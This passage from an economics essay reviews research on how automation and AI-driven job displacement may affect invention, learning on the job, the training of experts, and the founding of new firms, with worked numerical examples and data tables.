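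This weakens the strong claim considerably. Most of the people born from 1980 to 1984 presumably had jobs by their late twenties, and about 998 in 1,000 had no patent. Paid work alone had not turned their talent into patented inventions, though it may have led to smaller improvements that patents don't record. Hsieh and colleagues mention the future Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952. The only job she could get was as a legal secretary, which would have employed her without using her legal training. If a machine had replaced legal secretaries, that would not have been what kept her out of the law.

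But the same studies count against the view that progress needs only the small group who already invent. That group is small partly because many people with the ability to invent didn't grow up near inventors or have parents with degrees, so its size is a poor guide to how many people could contribute. A country that wants more inventors has good reason to give more people access to education and research careers. The studies also give some support to the weak claim, because a few displaced workers with unused ability might still have become inventors.

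It is hard to tell from this research how many would have done so. Hsieh and colleagues assume that people choose an occupation for life before they start work, so their model can't show what an adult would gain from changing occupation. Bell and colleagues look mainly at childhood. A 50-year-old clerk with a gift for mathematics may have had little chance of becoming an inventor even without automation, but a 22-year-old may still have had a good one. The olympiad results suggest that talented people can drop out at about that age. At least for invention, it is therefore more worrying if firms stop hiring graduates because a program does the junior work than if the clerk is displaced.

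### When parents lose their jobs

Displacement could also reduce the number of future inventors if it harms displaced workers' children. The evidence on schooling is mixed. Hilger (2016), in *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes*, used US tax records on 7 million fathers who lost their jobs when their children were between 12 and 29. Family income fell sharply, but the children were only slightly less likely to go to college and earned only slightly less early in their careers. Hilger left out children who could not be matched to one father, and these children may have been more vulnerable.

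*The impact of parental layoff on higher education investment* (2014) found a more serious effect by comparing families who had all been through a layoff. Children who were 15 to 17 when a parent was laid off were markedly less likely to enter higher education than those who were 21 to 23, most of whom would already have decided whether to go.

A child's age when a parent loses a job may explain some of the disagreement. In *When It Hurts the Most* (2026), Bingley, Cappellari and Ovidi compared children in Denmark whose mother or father worked at a closing plant with similar children whose parents did not. The two groups' school marks might have differed even without the closures, so they used difference-in-differences, subtracting the gap in marks between the same two groups among young people who were 17 to 22 when the plant closed, too old for the closure to have affected their marks.

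Children who were under two when a parent lost a job scored 0.04 standard deviations lower in mathematics at about age 16 and were 1.4 percentage points less likely to enter an academic upper-secondary programme. The effects were smaller for children who were older when the parent lost the job, and for mathematics marks they were not statistically significant. Researchers disagree, however, about which children suffer most. Bingley and colleagues report that a later version of *Childhood Shocks Across Ages and Human Capital Formation* (2023), by Carneiro, Salvanes and colleagues, finds the greatest harm in adolescence.

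None of these studies measures whether the children went on to invent, but the New York figures allow a rough estimate of how lower marks might affect invention. Children from the richest fifth of families there scored 0.65 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the rest, and matching the lower-income children's marks to theirs added 0.44 inventors per 1,000. If the effect is proportional, a fall of 0.04 standard deviations would mean about 27 fewer inventors per million children, or 5 percent of the 520 that lower-income families would otherwise produce. This assumes that marks affect inventing in the same way in both countries and at both ages.

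A parent's job can also expose a child to invention. Bell and colleagues found that children were more likely to become inventors if their fathers worked in an industry with many inventors, even when the fathers had no patents themselves. Children were 25 percent more likely to become inventors if the patent rate in their father's industry was one standard deviation higher. If a layoff moved a father from an industry one standard deviation above average to an average one, his child's chance could fall by up to a fifth. The true effect is probably smaller, because families in inventive industries differ in other ways and the child may already have had years of exposure. Still, a support worker laid off by an engineering firm might have contributed more to future invention through their children than through their own inventions.

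Lasting mass displacement could do more harm than plant closures did in Denmark, where about 70 percent of the affected workers had some job in the following year and the state offered unemployment benefits and subsidised childcare. Even there, the harm to the youngest children was concentrated in families with few savings and large falls in income. Replacing lost income would probably prevent much of that harm, but it would not restore the contact with inventors that children had through their parents' jobs.

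## What ordinary workers add on the job, and how they learn to do it

Most of the inventors counted so far held patents, but patent records leave out many of the small changes that make an existing technology cheaper, more reliable or more useful. If those changes account for a large part of progress, displacing ordinary workers does more harm than we would estimate from patents alone. Displacement could also do harm decades later, because many experts learned their trade in the kind of junior job that machines can now do.

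### Phelps and the grassroots

Phelps (2013), in *Mass Flourishing*, argued that many of the innovations in Britain and America from about 1820, and later in Germany and France, came from inside ordinary businesses, where large numbers of people tinkered and experimented. He was disputing the economist Joseph Schumpeter's early view that entrepreneurs found commercial uses for discoveries made by scientists and engineers. Phelps credited this innovation to the spread of values such as independence, a taste for challenges and a wish for self-expression, and blamed the later slowdown largely on their decline rather than on automation.

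In *Grassroots Dynamism*, Phelps (2021) describes a test comparing surveys from 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations. In the six countries where job satisfaction was most widespread, people also had an above-average liking for work that was interesting or challenging, or that called for initiative. A 2020 follow-up book estimated countries' rates of homegrown innovation after the Second World War. The rates were 1.02 for the United States, 0.76 for the United Kingdom and 0.55 for Finland, compared with 0.42 for Germany, 0.40 for Italy and 0.32 for France. The book also found better economic performance, including faster productivity growth, where people valued initiative and accepted competition.

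Reviewers liked the idea better than the data. In strategy+business' *The Rise and Fall of Western Innovation*, the economist Marc Levinson concludes that Phelps "doesn't prove his case". Phelps's 2013 book measures a country's dynamism by dividing the market value of its public companies by the output of its businesses. At the end of 2012, listed shares were worth 44 percent of economic output in Germany and 119 percent in the United States. Levinson replies that this gap may only reflect how many German firms are privately owned. The American ratio also more than doubled between 1988 and 2012, which by Phelps's measure should mean that the country had become more innovative. Phelps used productivity growth instead to argue that American innovation had declined.

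The comparisons might show that Americans innovate more than the French, but not whether the American innovators are machinists or engineers. This gap is more basic, because the effect of displacement depends on which workers innovate. Phelps also believes that most American innovation since the 1970s has come from Silicon Valley, a small part of the economy. If so, displacing workers in the rest of the country would remove fewer innovators now than in 1900.

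### Learning by doing

Factory records give better evidence that ordinary work produces improvements. In "The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing" (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that people learn by trying to solve problems, which production keeps giving them. Productivity can then rise as a by-product of making things, even if nobody does research.

In many industries, cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time a firm doubles the total number of units it has ever made. The usual equation for this learning curve is:

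c(x) = c(1) x^(−b)

Here c(x) is the cost of the x-th unit, c(1) is the cost of the first, and b sets how fast costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The eighth unit comes after three doublings, so it costs about 51 percent as much as the first (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

| Unit | Cost as a share of the first unit's |
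|---|---|
| 1st | 100% |
| 2nd | 80% |
| 4th | 64% |
| 8th | 51% |
| 64th | 26% |
| 1,024th | 11% |

The gains come quickly at first and then slow down. Going from the 8th unit to the 16th saves 20 percent, but the same saving after the 1,024th unit takes another 1,024 units. Jovanovic (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, infers that productivity growth on any single process probably has a limit, so long-run growth has to come from invention. Before reaching that limit, though, improvement has raised productivity in some activities by several hundred percent. *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’*, a book on Arrow's paper, combines learning with invention. In its account, experience lowers the labour needed per unit fairly smoothly, a gain that a history of inventions alone would leave out, while separate innovations arrive at random and lower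 it in jumps.

### Steel and ships

One of Arrow's examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which had no new investment for 15 years. Its output per hour of labour still rose by close to 2 percent a year, or about 35 percent in all. On the 20 percent curve, a rise that large would require total past output to reach about two and a half times its starting level. Arrow attributed the rise to experience because there seemed to be no other explanation. But furnace hands, foremen and engineers all learn from running a works, and the figures don't show whose experience mattered.

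Economists have paid even more attention to the Liberty ship, a standard American cargo ship of the Second World War. Sixteen shipyards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, according to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1999). The design stayed the same while the labour hours per ship fell steeply, so the fall looked like an almost pure case of learning.

Peter Thompson checked this against wartime records that earlier researchers had not used. In a draft, Thompson (1997) reported that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, equipment per worker also rose and the ships became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews. The published version, Thompson (2001), concludes that estimates of learning change considerably once they account for investment, and that part of the gain came from building lower-quality ships.

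Experience still explains much of the improvement in other wartime industries. Across American military products, about half of the fall in costs was associated with accumulated output and half with the passage of time. In aircraft factories, a 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of 1 percent, even after adjusting for how intensively the plants used their equipment. So learning by doing is real, but a raw learning curve can overstate its effect by a factor of about two.

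### Who has the ideas

A learning curve shows how much a plant improved, but not who improved it. Suggestion schemes, in which firms ask their workers for improvements, give better evidence of who did. The best known is Toyota's, and Yuzo Yasuda's history of it is titled *40 Years, 20 Million Ideas* (1991). Counts of this size suggest that many factory workers can improve something, and that much depends on whether the employer asks. The share of displaced people who would have contributed, p in the loss formula, could therefore be far higher for improvements than for patents.

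The average value, v, is correspondingly low. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of a million displaced workers would have made one suggestion a year worth $100. The total would be $100 million a year, but $100 per worker is far less than the wages a firm saves by automating the job. Replaceability is probably low as well, since nobody at another plant knows that a particular press jams on humid mornings. For the same reason, a fix for that press is worth little anywhere else. In Romer's theory, ideas are so valuable because everyone can use them at once, which isn't true of an improvement that stays in one plant.

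### When a machine takes over the task

Automating a task makes some of this knowledge useless. A handloom weaver's feel for the yarn was worth little once a power loom did the weaving. But workers also had to learn to use the new machines. The economist James Bessen found that new weavers in the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, needed months of practice to tend power looms at full speed. He estimates that over the nineteenth century, machines replaced 98 percent of the labour needed for a yard of cloth, but the number of factory weavers grew because cloth became cheap and people bought much more of it. Many workers therefore still learned to run the looms, though they were often not the people the looms had put out of work.

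The learning curve suggests that automation can even speed up learning. Suppose a workshop has already made 100,000 units by hand. On the 20 percent curve, making another 10,000 lowers the cost per unit by only 3 percent. If the workshop instead changes to a new process that has made only 1,000 units, the next 10,000 lower the cost per unit by 54 percent. Arrow's model also supports this, because it measures experience by investment in new equipment, and each new machine gives the people around it new problems to solve.

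This kind of learning depends on people being present. The equation counts the units produced, not the workers who made them. If one attendant now watches machines that replaced ten workers, the firm still learns as fast as before, provided that learning comes from the number of units. But if learning comes from people noticing what goes wrong, the firm has lost most of those who might notice. The learning may also move to the company that builds and repairs the machines, much as skilled mechanics in industrial Britain improved the engines they maintained.

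The loss of what displaced workers already knew is therefore mostly one-time, and often small if their process was old. The continuing loss is what they would have learned next, which could be close to nothing for someone who moves to the new machines and larger for someone who remains idle.

### Where experts come from

Workers also learn from one another, which may matter more than anything they discover for themselves. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. A junior banker can learn from a manual how to fill in a financial model, but learns when to distrust the result by working with someone who has seen such models fail.

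In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) builds a growth model based on this kind of learning. In a later revision of the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices all start the same, but experts differ in skill. Each expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them, and the expert hires N − I novices to do the rest. Novices who work for an expert become exactly as skilled as that expert.

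The model has as many novices as experts, but every project needs more than one novice, so the least skilled experts can't afford to hire any. If each project needs 1.7 novices, the best 59 percent of experts train the whole next generation, and the skills of the other 41 percent are lost. The next generation is therefore more skilled on average than the last. All growth in the model comes from novices learning from the best experts in this way. In the long run, output is multiplied each period by (N − I)^θ, where θ (theta) is larger the further the top experts stand above the rest.

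If machines take over more of the routine tasks, so that each project needs only 1.2 novices, every novice still finds a job. But employing them all now takes the best 83 percent of experts, so more novices learn from mediocre experts. With the paper's illustrative values, which the table uses, machines are twice as productive as novices, θ is 0.5, and growth falls from 30 percent per period to 10 percent.

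| Periods after automation | Output compared with no further automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Output jumps at first because the machines are better at the tasks, and because freeing novices from those tasks lets more experts run projects. The harm comes later, as best practice spreads more slowly. Counting what displaced novices contribute would miss this harm. Checking documents for a partner produces no new ideas, so p for these novices would be close to zero, yet some of them would have become the experts whom the next generation copied.

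In the first version of the paper, Enrique Ide estimated how large the effect might be in the United States. He assumed that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts, and that 65 percent of growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. Automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks would then lower annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent would lower it by about 0.35. After a century, the larger loss would leave output 16 to 20 percent below what it would have been, even after counting the initial gains from AI.

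These estimates leave out new junior roles and any help that AI gives to innovation. They also depend heavily on the 65 percent figure, which comes from research on how knowledge spreads between firms and countries. If only a third of growth came from passing on tacit knowledge, the loss from automating 30 percent of entry-level tasks would be 0.09 points under Ide's formula, instead of 0.35.

Ide cites direct evidence that it matters whom a beginner works with. In a study of a large American company by Emanuel and colleagues, younger software engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues. Paul Oyer found that economists who finished their training when few universities were hiring started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research output. This resembles the loss in the model, since the same people would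 probably have produced more research from a better start. But those economists faced a poor job market rather than automation, and nobody has yet traced where novices displaced by AI end up.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Automation can be worthwhile even if it slows growth, because the gains come first. Ide weighs these gains against the slower growth by adding up everyone's income over time, net of the cost of machines, and giving each period less weight than the one before. The discount factor β (beta) is the value today of one dollar of income in the next period. Automation lowers total welfare if and only if β is above a certain threshold, meaning that future income counts for enough.

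With the values in the table, and leaving out the cost of the machines, welfare falls if

1.683 / (1 − 1.095β) < 1 / (1 − 1.304β)

The left side is total income with the extra automation, which starts 68 percent higher but grows more slowly, and the right side is total income without it. The inequality holds if β is above about 0.62. Ide uses an illustrative β of 0.66, which is what a dollar is worth after ten years if it loses 4 percent of its value each year, so automation lowers welfare in this example. Including the cost of the machines would lower the threshold.

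Experts automate anyway because novices can't pay the full value of what they learn. A job under a top expert may be worth more to a novice than automating it would save the expert. But the novice has no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't repossess know-how if the borrower defaults. The most a novice can offer is to work for nothing. Once the wage reaches zero, the expert gains nothing from any further value the job has to the novice, and so has too little reason to keep it. If novices could pay to work, they would bid to keep the jobs most worth keeping.

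Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, show that long-run output can fall even if young people can borrow freely. In their model, workers choose between an ordinary job and a career in which junior work leads to a better-paid senior post. Suppose juniors earn $40,000 and seniors $60,000, and machines push junior pay down to $36,000. Cheaper junior work makes seniors more productive, and their pay rises to about $64,400. Total pay over the two stages rises by $400, but more of it comes late. For someone who values senior pay at two-thirds of its amount because it comes later, the value of the career falls from $80,000 to about $78,900. Fewer people therefore choose it, and the supply of experienced workers shrinks.

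If machines are much cheaper than juniors, the gain in productivity outweighs this effect. Asriyan and colleagues estimate that American robots, which cut costs by about 30 percent, raised output (including the value of work at home) by 2.6 percent. Without the shift away from careers that need experience, the gain would have been 3.5 percent. They also compared industries from 1970 onwards. For each standard deviation by which the tasks exposed to robots were skewed towards younger workers, employment fell by about 10 percent more, and the average age of the workforce rose. The comparison allows for each industry's overall exposure to robots, but industries with a stronger skew may have differed in other ways, such as competition from imports.

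Unlike Ide, they find no market failure. Any policy that prevented the fall in output would make somebody worse off, because workers who are already senior gain from higher pay without having had low pay as juniors.

### Whether AI can teach and firms can pay

Automation can also create jobs for novices. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts new work in cleaning data and checking formulas. Ide shows that a technology raises both growth and welfare if it adds enough valuable tasks of this kind. An expert with good machines may also run more projects at once and so hire more novices overall. This doesn't happen if the machines are only slightly better than novices, because they save the expert little time. And automating a task doesn't harm learning if the task involves no contact with the expert. Early data on junior hiring since 2022 fit a loss of jobs for novices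 better than a gain.

AI might also take over the teaching. In the first version of the model, Ide considered AI assistants that give beginners access to expert advice, and found that they could make up for part of the lost training. But they also give beginners less reason to accept low pay to learn from a person. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, cited in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), people randomly assigned to use AI acquired less skill. An AI designed as a tutor might do better than one designed to finish the task. If it did, beginners would no longer need a post with a top expert, and Ide's mechanism would be much weaker.

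Firms have long had a reason not to pay for training in general skills. As Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains, a bank that trains an analyst in such skills may lose the analyst to a rival that paid nothing. Junior work has been a way around this problem because it earns money while the junior learns. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income and has to recover the cost of training some other way.

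Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when training remains profitable. AI reduces what an employer can earn from a novice, but may increase what a trained expert can produce. Training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a graduate working with AI produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much value as AI alone. If AI alone produced work worth $50,000 a year, a graduate working with AI would have to produce more than about $136,000. Below this threshold, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it. A revised version of the paper compares the graduate instead with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, but the threshold is the same.

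So apprenticeship may survive if AI makes experts much better at their work, but it may disappear if AI can do that work nearly as well as they can. In the second case, losing human experts would also reduce output less, unless people were still needed to judge when the AI was wrong.

Employers could also redesign the junior job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a call-centre career that starts with first-line voice work, then moves to handling escalated cases, evaluating quality, designing the AI's conversations and finally supervising operations. Beginners would practise on the AI's output. It is not clear whether firms will pay for this or hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

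Each firm's choice also depends on what others do. In the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, people learn from the tasks left to them, and experienced managers use the same technology to create new tasks. If learning on the job matters enough, the same economy can end up in either of two states. In one, cheaper technology helps skilled managers create more work for beginners, who become skilled managers in turn. In the other, firms automate most or all entry-level work, so few people learn and there are too few skilled managers to create new tasks. Firms earn about the same profits in both, so they have little reason to move from the second to the first, and workers bear nearly all of the loss from staying in the second. Taxing the technology could backfire, because managers need it to create new tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising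 spending on new ones at the same rate.

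## Entrepreneurs, and whether losing a job produces them

Some people who lose a job, or never get a first one, start a firm. If many of them introduced new products or methods, their firms would make up for some of the progress lost through displacement. Whether this happens depends on what founders contribute and on whether the people who lose their jobs are the same people who start innovative firms.

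### What founders add

In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), Joseph Schumpeter distinguished entrepreneurs from inventors. Entrepreneurs carry out "new combinations", which he divided into five kinds: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new way of organising an industry. By this definition, the first person to sell frozen dough to bakeries is an entrepreneur even if they didn't invent freezing, but someone who opens a town's tenth bakery is not. Displaced workers could therefore contribute to progress without scientific training. For example, a warehouse clerk who could never design a robot might see a use for one in a trade that robot makers know nothing about.

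But founders can also get rich without adding to what an economy produces. In *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990), the economist William Baumol argued that a society's rules determine what its enterprising people do. In imperial China, wealth and standing came from public office, so talented men spent years preparing for the civil service examinations. A modern founder can prosper by suing competitors or finding loopholes in the tax code. So a rise in the number of founders after a wave of layoffs would not be enough to show that the layoffs had helped economic progress.

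Founders who do innovate probably add far more than they earn. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States after the Second World War kept only 2.2 percent of the surplus from their innovations, according to Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004). The surplus is the value to society above the cost of producing the innovation. At that rate, an innovator who gains $1 million creates about $45 million of surplus, and the remaining $44 million goes to other people, mostly customers. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* suggests that investors in the 1990s internet boom may have bid up share prices because they overestimated how much of the surplus innovating firms could keep.

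Nordhaus's figure is an average that includes large corporations, so it may not fit any particular founder. But it helps explain why job loss could be good for progress. An engineer who earns $100,000 a year, for example, might have an idea for a product that would bring in $60,000 a year. The engineer would stay in the job, although at Nordhaus's ratio the product would be worth about $2.7 million a year to society. If a machine takes over the job and the best other job pays $50,000, the engineer does better by starting the firm. The engineer is then $40,000 a year worse off, while society gains the product and still has the machine's output. The example applies only to displaced people who have such an idea.

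### How few firms innovate

Most founders don't drive economic progress. Hurst and Pugsley's *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (2011) studied American firms with 1 to 19 employees. In 2007 these made up about 90 percent of the 6 million firms with paid staff and employed about a fifth of the workers. Two-thirds of these small firms were in 40 of 294 industries, including plumbing, law, dentistry, restaurants and hairdressing. Most of the firms that survived stayed small. Very few reported spending money on research, obtaining a patent or even trademarking the company's name.

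Few of the owners had tried to innovate and failed. In a survey of people who were just starting a business, most said they did not want to grow large or develop anything new. More than half gave reasons such as being their own boss or choosing their own hours, 34 percent wanted the income, and 41 percent had a new product or a good business idea in mind (each person could give two answers). Owners who had started for reasons other than an idea were less likely to grow their businesses or innovate in the following years.

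If a laid-off electrician starts a firm in a town that already has electricians, the new firm will take most of its customers from them. This may help the electrician and lower local prices, but almost all of what the firm contributes to progress would have happened without it.

Even new firms that do innovate may account for only a modest part of growth. In *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow used changes in firms' employment to infer the sources of US productivity growth from 1983 to 2013. They reasoned that a firm with a better product gains workers, while a firm whose product it replaces loses them. They concluded that most growth came from established firms, because firms less than five years old employed too few people to have produced most of it. Very large gains and losses of jobs were also too rare for the replacement of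 rivals' products to have been the main source, so they concluded that established firms' improvements to their own products mattered more.

If they are right, an economy could lose more when automation removes people who improve products inside established firms than it gains from new founders. But a method that infers innovation from jobs will miss startups with a valuable product and hardly any staff, and AI may be making such startups more common.

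Judging by patent records, young firms' inventions seem to be more important individually. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents*, a 2026 article by Akcigit's co-author Goldschlag, compares inventors at firms less than six years old with inventors at firms that are at least 20 years old and have at least 1,000 employees. Inventors at the old firms filed 5 percent more patent applications, but their inventions received 35 percent fewer citations. If the 35 percent is per patent, an inventor at an old firm received about a third fewer citations in all. But by 2015 well over half of all inventors worked at old firms and less than 8 percent at young ones, so the old firms' inventors would still have received about five times as many citations in total. Established firms can therefore produce most of the growth even when young firms' patents are more influential.

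Inventors seldom start firms. The share who did fell by 0.3 percentage points, or 44 percent, between 2000 and 2015, which implies a drop from about 0.7 percent to 0.4 percent. Their firms start about 40 percent larger than other new firms and grow faster. The United States had two recessions in those years, so if job losses pushed some inventors into founding firms, too few did so to reverse the decline.

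### Whether job loss selects good founders or bad ones

Economists have two main theories of who stays in a job, and they have different implications for people who start firms after a layoff. In Robert Lucas's 1978 model, people become founders if they are good at running a firm. The most able have therefore already left their jobs, and those who start firms after a layoff are less able. Richard Kihlstrom and Jean-Jacques Laffont assumed in 1979 that people stay in jobs because they dislike risk. In that case, many people who would be able founders are working for a salary, and any firms they started after a layoff could be as good as anyone else's.

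Hacamo and Kleiner (2022), in *Forced Entrepreneurs*, tested these theories using the careers of 640,000 American workers. They compared people of the same sex who had studied the same subject at the same college but graduated a year apart, and so entered better or worse job markets. Students choose a college years before they graduate, so they could hardly have foreseen the difference.

In a 2020 draft, Hacamo and Kleiner report that a rise of 10 percentage points in a state's unemployment rate added 2.1 points to the share of graduates who started a firm, nearly doubling it from the usual 2.2 percent. A 10-point rise is about twice the increase in national unemployment in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. The gap between graduates who faced higher unemployment and those who faced lower unemployment persisted for years, which suggests that the extra firms would not otherwise have existed.

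According to the published version, the forced founders' firms were more likely than other founders' firms to survive, innovate and attract venture capital (money from investors who buy shares in young companies). This is hard to reconcile with Lucas's theory. The draft also reports a survey in which more than 1,100 people from the sample chose between lotteries. Founders who had graduated into a weak job market were more risk-averse than other founders, as Kihlstrom and Laffont's theory predicts. The published version gives more weight to a different explanation, that poor job markets disproportionately affect high earners, who start more successful firms.

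Hacamo and Kleiner deliberately included many graduates of selective colleges in their sample, which contains founders of Dropbox, Airbnb and Instagram. About 15 percent of the firms received venture capital, nearly five times the rate for new American firms in general, and 6 percent obtained a patent. The results are therefore weak evidence about displaced warehouse workers, and more relevant to graduates who can't get a first job because AI now does the junior work. But a graduate who starts a firm in a recession can expect employers to be hiring again in a few years if the firm fails, a fallback that graduates won't have if entry-level jobs are gone for good.

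### People who leave firms in trouble

Older workers may also start firms when their employer runs into difficulty. *Destructive Creation at Work* (Babina, 2019) uses census records to follow employees who left American public companies for startups founded between 1990 and 2008. It compares companies with large debts to companies with small debts when a sudden slump hits their industry. Those with large debts have more trouble paying for new projects, so the comparison separates the effect of an employer's financial trouble from the effect of the slump itself.

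After a slump, departures to startups rose by 21 percent more at companies whose debts had been one standard deviation higher. On average, 1.5 percent of employees leave for a startup within three years, so the increase is about 3 people per 1,000. These figures include early employees as well as founders. The startups survived longer and paid better than typical new firms, and they created about a third as many jobs as the distressed companies lost. Workers who had earned above-median wages accounted for the startups' faster growth.

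Babina's explanation is that a company short of money can't pursue all its good projects, so employees take some of them elsewhere. This fits the finding that the effect was larger in technology and services, where much of a firm's value lies in what its employees know, and smaller in states that enforce noncompete agreements, which stop people from leaving to work for or start a rival.

A company that automates, by contrast, usually has more money afterwards, so it can keep the good projects and dismiss the people it no longer needs. Many of the founders Babina studied also left their jobs by choice. Their experience suggests that a job can give people ideas for new firms as well as keep them from starting one. Babina cites an earlier finding that 71 percent of founders had copied or adapted an idea from a previous job. Someone who has never been hired has no such ideas to use, and after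 ten years without work, a person's ideas from earlier jobs are old.

Weak job markets can also help startups that already exist. Bias and Ljungqvist (2023), in *Great Recession Babies*, studied 6,946 American startups that applied for their first patent between 2002 and 2009. The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are much slower than others, so chance helped decide which startups received their patent, and could then get going, during the recession.

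Startups that received their patent during the recession were 12.1 percent more likely to survive to their seventh anniversary, and their later patents were more original. They seem to have done better mainly because they kept their inventors. Normally, 43 percent of startups lost at least one founding inventor within three years of the patent. For recession startups the figure was as much as 25 percentage points lower, probably because established companies were hiring less.

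This is good evidence that innovative startups benefit when their staff have few other offers, but not that people who lose their jobs make good founders, because these inventors had applied for a patent before they knew when the decision would come. About 16 percent of the startups chose to begin in the recession even though their patent arrived at another time. Bias and Ljungqvist found that these startups looked strong on average, and doubt that their founders were forced into starting them.

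The successful founders in all of this research were mostly graduates, high earners or inventors. None of the studies separately examines low-paid workers who lost their jobs to automation.

### Business applications since ChatGPT

The quickest American indicator of new firms is applications for an employer identification number, the tax number a business needs before it can pay staff. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared monthly applications in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with those in March 2026. The higher a sector's exposure score in the table, the more AI can help with its work.

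| Sector | AI exposure score | October 2022 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | 18,100 | 19,300 | +7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.71 | 52,600 | 76,700 | +46% |
| Information | 1.11 | 8,200 | 11,400 | +38% |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.59 | 25,100 | 33,100 | +32% |
| Retail | −0.05 | 69,900 | 77,200 | +10% |
| Manufacturing | −0.41 | 7,500 | 7,000 | −7% |
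| Transport and warehousing | −0.95 | 36,100 | 32,400 | −10% |
| Construction | −1.10 | 42,900 | 46,000 | +7% |
| All 19 sectors | | 419,000 | 477,600 | +14% |

Applications generally grew faster in the more exposed sectors, though finance, the most exposed, is an exception. Growth was about 15 percentage points higher for each additional point of exposure. The link has been statistically significant in every month since May 2024 and is getting stronger. Professional services account for about two-fifths of the net increase in applications. Gallacher can't rule out that something other than AI caused the growth in these sectors.

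A count of business applications doesn't measure innovation, because a consultant who loses a job and registers to do the same work freelance counts as much as the founder of a biotechnology company. The number of applicants who say they plan to pay wages has fallen since 2022. Gallacher estimates a fall of about 28 percent in a sector with an exposure score of zero, which is near the middle of the range. The fall was smaller in more exposed sectors, but even for a sector as exposed as finance, the fitted line implies about 5 percent fewer such applications than before ChatGPT.

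The increase has therefore come from people who do not expect to hire anyone, at least at first. Some may be using AI to do the work employees would have done, and others may be freelancing until they find a job. The Census Bureau's projections of how many applicants will become employers are more favourable, but estimates based on them are imprecise.

### New firms in industries exposed to AI

Counts of new firms are better evidence than counts of business applications. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, measured each American industry's exposure to generative AI by the tasks for which people were using the AI model Claude in December 2024. They used difference-in-differences to compare more and less exposed industries from 2020 to 2024. After generative AI spread, the number of new firms rose by over 20 percent more in the more exposed industries. Monthly business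 applications, which they could compare only across broad sectors, rose by 3.8 percent more. The new firms were also more spread out, with more of them in places that had little venture capital or few specialists in the industry.

Bena and colleagues studied a separate sample from Crunchbase, a startup database that investors use. After generative AI spread, startups in the more exposed categories began with nearly 25 percent fewer employees relative to other startups. If 20 percent more firms each hired 25 percent fewer people, employment at new firms would fall by 10 percent. But in official records, employment at firms in their first two years rose by 7.4 percent more in exposed industries. The results probably differ because Crunchbase lists mainly technology companies, while the official records cover employers of all kinds.

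Many of these startups do sell something new. Among those founded since 2023 with informative enough websites, 42.8 percent offered a product that depended on generative AI. Only 1.3 percent of the AI startups in the full sample built models or the infrastructure beneath them, while 57 percent adapted AI to a particular industry or kind of work. A firm that adapts a language model to the paperwork of dental practices is a fair example of Schumpeter's new combinations. But about 44 percent of the AI startups relied heavily on other companies' models. Those companies might be able to offer the same product themselves, so such a startup could contribute to progress and still be easy to replace.

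*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, examines why AI leads to more firms. It scores industries by how much AI can help with the early tasks of starting a business, and checks the scores against a survey of 582 new American founders. Firm formation rose by over 10 percent more in the industries where AI could help most. The increase was concentrated where founders need to try many ideas before one works, which suggests AI made trying ideas cheaper. A working paper by Marchesi and Tang (2026) with the same title reaches a similar conclusion, according to Bena and colleagues.

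The dissertation found no evidence that AI had made up for skills founders lacked. The new firms were more likely to survive and grew faster, and the dissertation attributes this to AI helping able founders the most. If so, cheap AI tools alone would not turn most displaced workers into successful founders.

Chinese data suggest that AI can also bring in people with less experience. In *AI as Cofounder*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined 12.8 million firms registered in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into about 160,000 areas of roughly 5 square kilometres each, and compared areas that had many AI patents before 2020 with other areas in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the areas with many AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. The average across all areas was 4.8 new firms per quarter, but that includes many places where few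 firms start, so the areas with many AI patents probably saw much less than a doubling.

Small firms accounted for the whole increase, with about eight more per quarter, while the number of new large firms fell by three. A larger share of the small firms had founders who had not registered another firm in the previous three years. But the biggest increases were in retail and business services, and the change in software was not statistically significant. Many of these firms may be like the small American businesses that Hurst and Pugsley described, but using AI for their marketing and accounts.

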